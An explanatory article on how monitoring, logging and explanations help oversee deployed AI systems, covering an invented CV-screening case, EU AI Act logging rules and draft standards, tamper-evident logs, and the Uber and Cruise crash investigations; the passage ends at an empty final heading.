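# Monitoring, observability and explainability as tools for overseeing AI systems in regulated settings

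## What monitoring, observability and explainability mean

Monitoring, observability and explainability are three ways to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does after an organisation deploys it. Regulators, auditors and these organisations rely on these methods, especially in fields such as banking, medicine and road transport, where someone must answer to an authority for a system's decisions. Testing before release is not enough, because developers test under controlled conditions and many current systems can produce different outputs for the same input.

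Monitoring a system means repeatedly measuring its behavior against expected values and responding when it departs from them. Observability is the degree to which someone can use a system's records to reconstruct what happened inside it in a particular instance. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get correct and usable reasons for a particular output.

### One refused applicant

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A logistics company receives 3,000 job applications a month and screens them with software from an outside firm. The firm is the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The software converts each CV to text, extracts facts such as years of experience, and computes a score from 0 to 100. Anyone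 who scores below 60 gets an automatic refusal. Ana, an applicant with six years of warehouse experience, scores 41.

The company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The share of refusals has stayed near 70 per cent all year, and the gap between men and women is within the company's limit. One mistaken refusal among 3,000 decisions moves the monthly figure by only a thirtieth of a percentage point, so Ana's refusal could not have set off an alarm. If the share had jumped to 85 per cent, the company would have known to investigate but not where to look.

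The system's records are more useful here. They show that Ana's file arrived at 14:02 with two pages, that the converter failed on page two, that the software continued with "experience: 1 year", and that the refusal went out a minute later without anyone opening the file. This depends on the converter logging the failure. If it didn't, the records show an applicant with a one-page CV and a year's experience, and an overseer who trusts them will find the refusal reasonable.

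According to the explanation, Ana lost 25 points for short experience and would have passed with four years of it. This correctly describes how the software computed the score, but it is wrong about Ana, as page two of her CV shows. She could spot the error at once if the company gave her this reason, but an official without her CV would probably accept it. A recruiter who confirms each refusal might also miss it because of automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

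### Observability in control theory

The word observability comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, described a system by its state, the smallest set of numbers needed to predict its future behaviour. Engineers can usually measure only some quantities directly, such as a car's speed, and these are called outputs. Kalman called a system completely observable if measuring its outputs for a finite time is enough to work out its exact state.

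Two variables suffice to show how a system can fail that test. The example here adapts one from Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*. Let x₁ and x₂ be the state, let v be the only output, and let a prime mark a rate of change:

x₁′ = x₁  x₂′ = −2x₂  v = x₂

The output falls steadily towards zero, along the same curve whether x₁ starts at 0 or at 5. If x₁ starts at 5, it grows without limit, and no measurement of v, however long or precise, will reveal this. Gilbert called such cases "hidden instabilities" and warned that they could physically damage a system whose visible behaviour looked fine.

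If x₁ feeds into x₂, so that x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂, then x₁ = v′ + 2v, because v equals x₂. An engineer can compute the hidden variable from the output and its rate of change, without adding a sensor. The general test for two variables multiplies the row of coefficients that produces the output, here (0, 1), by the matrix of the system's equations. If the resulting row is a multiple of the original, part of the state cannot be determined from the output. The unconnected system gives (0, −2), which is a multiple of (0, 1), and the connected one gives (1, −2), which is not.

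Examining a system only from outside can miss part of it. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that the inputs can influence and the outputs can reveal. Suppose an auditor sends the screening software thousands of test CVs and notes the scores. If the software also stores a guess at each applicant's age but does not use it in the score, the auditor will never learn of the guess. This is only an analogy, since Kalman's results concern linear systems and a hiring system cannot be described in two simple equations.

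### What software engineers made of the word

Honeycomb, which sells diagnostic tools for software, says it borrowed the term "observability" in 2016 from the Wikipedia entry on control systems, then spent a couple of years working out how it might apply to programs. Large services now consist of many small programs on many machines, and they fail in ways that nobody has seen before. Honeycomb (2017) advised engineers to record as much context as possible, because they could not predict which question they would have to answer next.

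Kalman's strict definition of observability did not carry over to software. Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who helped create a well-known tool for tracing programs, argued in 2018 that software is too complex for anyone to know its whole internal state, so every program would fail Kalman's yes-or-no test. According to a Packt textbook, he preferred to define observability as a system's capacity to let a human ask and answer questions about it. Under this definition, observability is a matter of degree, and engineers build it through instrumentation, which means adding code that emits records.

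OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide from a project that sets common formats for such records, lists three main kinds:

- A log is a time-stamped record of an event, which a system writes automatically: "14:02:07, page 2, conversion failed".
- A metric is a number that engineers follow over time, such as the share of refusals per day.
- A trace is a set of linked records that follow one request or task through all the components that handled it, here from the arrival of Ana's file to the refusal.

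Metrics are used mostly for monitoring, while logs and traces let people review a single case. Some laws now call for logs, including the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. But logs that suit an engineer may not suit a regulator. A single request can generate 50 to 100 events, so Honeycomb advised engineers in 2017 to "sample heavily", that is, to keep only a fraction. A sample is enough to find a fault that affects thousands of requests, but it doesn't help Ana if the company discarded the records of her application.

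Some engineers still use "monitoring" only for metrics and alarms, while others use it for everything. One engineer on a Google podcast conceded that monitoring is a degree of observability, though not necessarily the highest.

### Reasons from the model, and reasons added afterwards

Some models are interpretable by design, meaning they need no separate explanation. If the provider had sold the company a scorecard with ten points for each year of experience, fifteen for a forklift licence and a pass mark of 60, anyone could recalculate a score and see where the applicant fell short.

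A neural network computes its score from thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, so it is not as easy to read. A provider may still prefer one because it predicts better on some tasks. People who want reasons for its output then need a post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate method produces from the finished model. Ana's case included two kinds. "Short experience cost 25 points" is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. There are several ways to compute that share, and they can give different results. "With four years she would have passed" is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change.

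Explanations are weakest on faithfulness, the extent to which they match what actually produced the output. The scorecard's explanation always matches, but a post-hoc method may only approximate the model, so its explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong. For example, it could cite "too little experience" even when something else drove the score. If the screening software ran on a language model, it might also produce a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text the model writes before its answer or action. Although this text comes from the model itself, its faithfulness is equally uncertain.

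### Drift, and the answers that never arrive

A system that worked at release can start to fail even if nobody changes it. Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs or in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If a nearby warehouse closes and applications from older workers double, the inputs have drifted, and the company can detect this by comparing recent applications with those the provider used to build the model. Now suppose the company automates its own warehouse and the same sort of people still apply. Years of manual picking no longer predict who will do the job well, but the company cannot detect this change from the applications.

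To notice this, the company needs ground truth, meaning the real outcome or correct answer to check an output against. It gets ground truth for the people it hires perhaps a year later, in a performance review. It never gets any for Ana, because nobody finds out how an applicant would have done in a job she did not get. The company can therefore count its bad hires but not the good workers it refused. The refusal rate can stay at 70 per cent month after month even if the model has lost all its predictive value.

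### What practitioners report

It is hard to say how common such difficulties are, but people who work on monitoring do complain of them. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered these complaints for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the results in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, held three online workshops in April and May 2025, and extended their reading to 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks by theme. The publication thanks about 200 outside experts, as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. An appendix gives a total of over 250 participants, but the attendance it lists for the three workshops adds up to 216.

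Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' and researchers' views but did not test any monitoring method, so their publication cannot show which methods work. How often a topic came up also depends on who attended, and about 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column applies each to the invented screening software.

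| Category | Question | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Later performance of the people hired |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Failed file conversions per day |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | How often recruiters overrule a score, and why |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | CVs with hidden text meant to raise the score |
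| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws and directives? | Refusal rates by sex and age |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Applicants whom many employers refuse through the same software |

Rao and colleagues' scheme is broad because they count any measurement as monitoring, including plain data collection. They therefore put transparency to users under human factors and problems with logs under operational monitoring, though other writers would class the first as explainability and the second as observability.

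The publication separates gaps, which are areas with too little research or attention, from barriers, which are known obstacles. It counts the lack of trusted standards for methods and tools as a gap. Workshop participants said it is often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and what to do after finding an anomaly. The lack of a plan for anomalies seems the more serious problem, because a company can collect data and never act on it if nobody has agreed on a baseline or on how large a departure from it should trigger a review.

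Missing ground truth is a barrier to monitoring. Dolin and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, describe correct answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The problem is worse for language models, because evaluators often have no reliable reference for judging whether an answer is right.

Other obstacles arise when organisations do not share information. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. Deployers complain that they cannot see what outside suppliers do with their data. Sharing logs would help, but logs may contain personal data that organisations cannot lawfully share without consent.

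Fragmented logging is also a barrier. When the parts of a system run on different machines, each part keeps its own records, and someone has to collect them and put them in order to reconstruct the history of one case. In Ana's case, the converter might belong to someone other than her, the company or the provider. Its error message would then be in a log that neither the company nor the provider can open, and the trace of her application would stop where page two went missing.

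## The EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems

To explain Ana's refusal, an overseer needs the converter's error message, but the converter may never have recorded it, or it may be in an outside company's log. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses both problems for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control.

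Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on machinery, toys and medical devices. Or it can serve a purpose listed in Annex III, in fields such as biometrics, education, law enforcement and employment. Software that scores job applicants, for example, falls under Annex III.

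The logging duty does not bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to move the duty's start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment's preamble lists delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the law.

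### What the system must record

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The provider has to build this function in, so a deployer's handwritten notes are no substitute. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. That means a change which the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and which affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. Using the hiring score to decide whom to dismiss would probably qualify.
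- Helping the provider monitor the system after sale, for example by counting failed file conversions across all its customers.
- Helping the deployer monitor the system in use, for example by counting refusals that went out without review.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as station cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist. These logs must record at least the start and end of each period of use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

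With these four items, an investigator can find out which picture led the police to stop someone and who confirmed the match, but not how often the cameras missed a wanted person, because the minimum covers only input that produced a match. It also leaves out the number of faces compared, which is needed to calculate a rate of false matches. A log of every face would allow these calculations, but it would also record everyone who walked through the station.

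The Act has no such list for screening software, so the provider must decide whether the score, the pass mark or a failed conversion is an event "relevant" to the three purposes.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

As adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, sets a different period. The provider will hold most of the logs if the screening software runs on its servers, while the company will hold most of them if it has installed the software on its own machines.

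The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a hiring system. A company may delete the logs that link new workers to their scores and a model version before their first performance reviews. An applicant who begins to suspect discrimination after eight months could find that the logs are gone. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for much longer, ten years after they put the system on the market.

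The words "under its control" may not cover the log of a third firm that runs the file converter, which leaves another gap. Article 25 partly closes it by requiring the provider and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Parliament and Council of the EU added breaches of this rule to the list of infringements that can lead to a fine. A provider could therefore insist on access to the converter's error log, although the Act does not mention such logs specifically.

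Authorities can demand logs from the provider under Article 21 if they give reasons. The amended Act gives further powers to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The Office supervises, among other systems, those built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that develops the model. Its officials may enter premises, copy records and order a company to explain its system. They may also order the company to retain data, but this only protects logs that still exist when the order arrives.

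Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, for documentation that companies hold under it. The authority must request that documentation from the provider or deployer where necessary. People affected by a system's decisions have no right to the logs under these provisions, although Article 86 gives some of them a right to an explanation of a decision.

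### Monitoring after sale, and serious incidents

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as customers use it, and to check that it still complies with the Act. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan. A Council of the EU document lists removing a harmonised plan among the simplifications proposed for the Act. This would give providers more freedom over what they measure. The Commission has also announced guidelines on this monitoring and on incident reports, according to a text on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange documents.

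Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, follow the provider's instructions and pass relevant data back to the provider. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use.

Article 73 deals with serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Suppose the converter fails mostly on long CVs, and older applicants send longer CVs. The software would then reject qualified older applicants more often, which could breach EU law against age discrimination and so count as a serious incident.

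The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. In the CV example, the company could see the gap from its refusal rates by age, but the provider would need log entries that connect failed conversions to the length of each file to find the cause.

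Lawyers can read the start date of Articles 72 and 73 in different ways. The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Article 12, while Articles 72 and 73 belong to a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which both apply to AI in certain Annex I products. But Mondaq notes that the EU also postponed Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk. If no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, Articles 72 and 73 have nothing to apply to until then, which seems the more natural reading.

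### What the draft standards add

Article 12 does not define "event" or specify how much detail is enough. Technical standards are meant to do both. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who complies with it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

Two draft standards concern logging. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the Act.

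Neither standard was final when Smith wrote on 5 June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft, the last stage before publication, and prEN 18229-1 had gone out to national standards bodies for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the international version as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication this year, but still labels the European version a final draft.

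A standards catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for prEN 18229-1, six months before the logging duty starts for Annex III systems. The draft reached the comment stage in May 2026, 15 months after the due date listed in the same catalogue. Another delay of that length would leave providers without the standard when the duty starts.

The European Committee for Standardization's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN, 2026) defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. This matters in Ana's case because a converter can lose a page without raising an error. If the software expects text from two pages and receives text from one, the missing text counts as an event.

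CEN also defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from automatic logs, "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This requires less than full observability. The screening software could pass this test on the day it refused Ana, because it was the approved version and was doing the job it was approved for, even though it had only half of her CV.

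How much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could do. Under the draft, the provider describes the hazardous situations it has identified, and the characteristics of those situations determine which extra requirements apply. For example, if the harm is irreversible, the provider must set a retention period long enough for people to identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even when the person affected is unaware of it. A provider that classed hidden discrimination as irreversible would therefore need to keep logs long enough for someone to discover it, which could take far more than six months.

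Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry can contain a timestamp, the component or person it came from, an event-type code, the data itself and a severity level. The provider chooses which events to log according to risk. It must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, along with the accuracy of its timestamps and what the system does if the log runs out of memory.

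VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, says the same draft requires the log to record, after an error, the failed operation, any retries, the fallback used and whether the system notified anyone. In Ana's case, the log would contain entries for page two and for the fallback to "experience: 1 year" and, presumably, a note that no recruiter received a warning.

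### One record from the screening software

The following invented record shows what the software might write when it scores Ana's application in 2028.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 14:02:09, Central European Time |
| Event | Score computed |
| Model version | 3.2.1 |
| Reference to the input | Application 20871, converted text |
| Score | 41 |
| Threshold | 60 |
| Reviewer | None |
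| Override | None |

The record is short, but an inspector can use it to answer several questions:

- When did the software score the application? The time also allows the inspector to find other entries from the same minute.
- Which model produced the score? If the provider has kept version 3.2.1 and the company has kept the converted text, they can run the model again and check for a score of 41.
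- Did the software apply the correct pass mark? The inspector can compare 60 with the threshold that the company had approved.
- Did anyone review the case? According to the record, nobody did.

Other questions need different evidence:

- Why was the score low? The record contains the result of the calculation but none of the steps, so the inspector needs an explanation of the model's output.
- Did the software read the whole CV? The reference leads to the converted text, which has only one page. The inspector would discover the loss only from the converter's own entry or the original file.
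- Was the score right? There is no ground truth for an applicant whom the company refused.
- Did the same fault affect other people? To find out, the inspector has to search the logs of all applications.

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a name in the reviewer field proves only that someone using that person's account confirmed the refusal. The entry "Reviewer: M. Weber; override: none" could mean that Weber read the CV and agreed with the score, or that she confirmed forty refusals in two minutes. Logging when she opened and closed each file would help to distinguish the two.

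### Detecting later changes

Suppose someone at the company changes "Reviewer: None" to "Reviewer: M. Weber" after Ana complains. In an ordinary database this may leave no sign. Hash-chaining makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same string. The system computes a hash for each new entry from that entry and the previous hash:

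hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the scores 41, 72 and 58 produce the hashes 41, 59 and 71. If someone later changes the first score to 61, the hashes become 61, 99 and 51. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 51 at the end instead of 71 and knows that someone has altered the log.

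Anyone could get around this toy function by adjusting another score until the last hash was 71 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

The company could still change an entry and then recompute every later hash. To make such changes detectable, it can regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, for example to an auditor every night. An altered log will then no longer match the auditor's hash. The company can still change a new entry undetected until it sends the next hash, so shorter intervals give more protection. A draft by ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, instead places a write-only log store outside the system, where an employee could add entries but not rewrite old ones.

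These methods protect an entry only after the system has written it. If the converter never records the failure on page two, the chain will still be valid. If a clock is wrong or the software records the wrong model version, the chain will preserve the mistake. ISO/IEC asks for log data that is accurate, complete and free from tampering, and hash-chaining helps only with tampering. CEN defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so an unaltered log can still lack integrity by that definition.

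An auditor cannot check a log's completeness or accuracy from the log alone. Checking completeness requires a second source, such as the company's mail server. If the server shows that 3,012 applications arrived in March and the screening log contains 2,987 scores, 25 applications are unaccounted for. To test accuracy, the auditor can submit a few CVs with known contents and compare the resulting entries with what actually happened.

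### How much to log

According to the introduction to ISO/IEC's draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which supports the software engineers' advice to record as much as possible. A full log also gives the provider less opportunity to leave out events that might embarrass it.

Cost is a weak objection to logging for a system like this one. With 3,000 applications a month, 100 events per application and a kilobyte per event, six months of logs take up 1.8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Video needs far more storage. A camera that produces 5 megabits per second fills 54 gigabytes a day, so 100 cameras would need almost a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for six months. AI agents also produce long traces, since they may take hundreds of steps for one request. ISO/IEC acknowledges that logging adds cost and can slow a system down,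 and it allows the frequency of recording to vary with the situation, for example by rising during a cyberattack.

Data protection is a more serious objection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a purpose, and only for as long as they need it. A full log of the screening software would contain the CVs of thousands of people who never got a job, perhaps with guesses about their age or health. A thief could steal it, and the company could use it for purposes the applicants didn't expect. If managers use the log to count each recruiter's overrides, recruiters may also stop overruling the software even when it is wrong.

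Logging also protects privacy, because without logs nobody can tell who looked at an applicant's file. For this reason, Swiss data-protection rules require records of access to personal data in some cases. According to the FDPIC, Switzerland's data-protection commissioner, organisations must keep these logs for at least a year, store them separately from the system and use them only for narrow purposes such as checking compliance. Switzerland is outside the EU, but a company could apply the same restrictions to the screening log, including a ban on using it to rate recruiters.

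The company can also keep less personal data in the log itself. The record above contains an application number instead of a CV. If the company stores CVs elsewhere and later deletes Ana's, the hash chain remains valid because the CV was never part of it. But nobody can then rerun the model on her text or discover that page two was missing. If the company also removes names from the log, it must still be able to find Ana's record if she complains. It could keep the list that links names to application numbers separately and give only a few people access.

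Checks for discrimination need sensitive data too. A company must know its applicants' ethnic origin to compare refusal rates by ethnic group, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU widened an exception so that deployers as well as providers may use this data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only exceptionally, where strictly necessary, and with safeguards. The exception provides a legal basis for particular checks, but hardly for a permanent log of every applicant's ethnic origin.

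The freedom to choose which events to log is harder to defend, because the provider helps decide what evidence an authority may later use against it. A provider that never thought of lost pages as a hazard has little reason to log them, and CEN's question about irreversible harm applies only to hazards that the provider has identified. But a fixed list for all high-risk systems would suit few of them, since a record that is essential for a surgical robot may be meaningless for hiring software. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of CEN's draft, includes a clause on "continual reassessment of events to log", so a provider could not rely only on the choice it made before release.

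An authority can also examine the provider's choice of which events to log. If the provider has to justify its criteria in the technical documentation, as ISO/IEC's draft requires, an inspector can ask, before any applicant complains, why failed conversions are missing from the list. This works only if the inspector knows enough about such software to notice the omission.

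## Crash records of automated cars in Tempe and San Francisco

Automated test cars rarely have the converter's problem of an unrecorded event, because their developers store almost everything the cars sense and decide. Two crashes in the United States tested how much such records help an overseer. On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Uber gave its data to federal investigators, who could explain most of the crash. Cruise first showed regulators a video over a poor internet connection, and some of them left the meeting without knowing that the car had dragged anyone.

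### Tempe, second by second

Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo and put an employee behind the wheel as a safety driver, to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was traveling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame. The timeline below comes from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Radar made the first detection, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, made the later ones.

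| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Stationary and next lane, by turns | None |
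| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Safety driver turns the wheel |

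The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the woman.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. With only one known position, it could not calculate her speed or direction, so it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow her lane like a vehicle. It could have predicted that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB traced this to the design, which did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

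Uber had also limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s² each second. At 20 m/s (45 mph), the brakes would take 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the limit, while the car covered about 26 metres and slowed to 15 m/s. It would then need another 15²/(2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres to stop. The car therefore had to start braking roughly 42 metres from the woman, or just over two seconds away at its original speed. Two seconds before impact, the software still classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

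About 22 metres remained when the system recognised the emergency. Tempe police estimated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, about 9 m/s². At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop, plus the distance it travelled while the brakes built up force. Immediate full braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact far slower. Uber had instead programmed the system to wait one second and then brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether.

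### Evidence from outside the driving records

The driving records show the one-second wait but not the reason for it. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. Uber and Volvo also had to explain why Volvo's own emergency braking was off. They said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

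Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so these figures are probably optimistic.

Investigators needed several sources to establish what the safety driver was doing. Footage from a camera facing her showed that she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, but not what she was looking at. She said that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been attending to the tablet she used to report events. The tablet's data showed that nobody had used it for the last 19 minutes. Police obtained records from streaming services, which showed that her account had played a television show throughout the trip.

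The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor. Evidence of the weak oversight came from interviews, policies and staff records. Uber had no safety division, and the previous autumn it had reduced the crew from two people to one. Managers could review video of the drivers but seldom did, and then usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of this driver before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

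The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the data and, on request, a playback that the investigators used to build the timeline. A senior Uber employee and a Volvo director were members of the investigating group. It is hard to investigate without such help, since outsiders may be unable to read a developer's data, but relying on it gives a company a chance to leave things out.

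The NTSB could check part of Uber's data against Volvo's own control modules, which had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data. The modules' figures for the car's motion agreed with Uber's. But Uber was the only source for the software's changing classifications. Those entries are unfavorable to Uber, which is some reason to trust them, but a weaker one than a matching second record would be.

### What Cruise knew and what regulators saw

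In San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Much of the evidence about the next day comes from an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose clients were Cruise and GM. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that they quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but said nothing about GM's.

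Cruise had a 14-second video within minutes, but it ended before the dragging. Other evidence arrived overnight:

- By 2:23 a.m., Cruise's incident database held a contractor's photos and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood along the car's path.
- At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues in a chat channel that the car had apparently moved one or two car lengths after the impact. He had worked this out from data sent to the staff who assist the cars remotely.
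- At 6:28 a.m., employees received a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging. It had been ready since 2:14, but the system notified nobody until it had processed the rest of the car's data.

More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise met officials that day. Its staff planned to play the 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions.

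The plan failed at the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The video froze or went blank several times, and the presenter stopped it after the impact to take questions and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Two officials remarked at the end that the video was worth a thousand words. Cruise sent the file less than three hours later, and NHTSA staff discovered the dragging when they watched it.

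Officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permits, saw a video later that morning. The DMV maintains that the video ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered the full version being shown, and an examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the presenter had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that connection problems may have kept viewers from seeing the end. Several employees also recalled that some officials, shocked at seeing the woman injured, had not watched all of it.

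A week later the DMV asked for longer footage from all nine cameras. Cruise showed it a new compilation from six, without the low front cameras that had the clearest view of the dragging. The DMV insisted on the 45-second version and received it that day, 13 October. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

These events support the idea that a good record serves oversight only if the overseer receives all of it and can watch it more than once. NHTSA could replay its file, while the DMV had to rely on a screening that Cruise controlled. Even in a flawless screening, officials might have missed a few seconds in one of nine small pictures, though a sentence from Cruise would have been enough to alert them.

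Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, whose Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. One of the people who had to approve it, a company lawyer, considered the dragging the "biggest issue", according to notes from that morning, but nobody discussed adding it. The ten-day report said there were no updates. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, a month after the crash, following pressure from GM.

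The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the car's behaviour and the failure to disclose it. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. During 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 in a settlement with the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA over the incomplete reports and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. In the criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's view that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The payments were small for a company of Cruise's size, and losing the permits probably hurt it more. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

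### What the rules require

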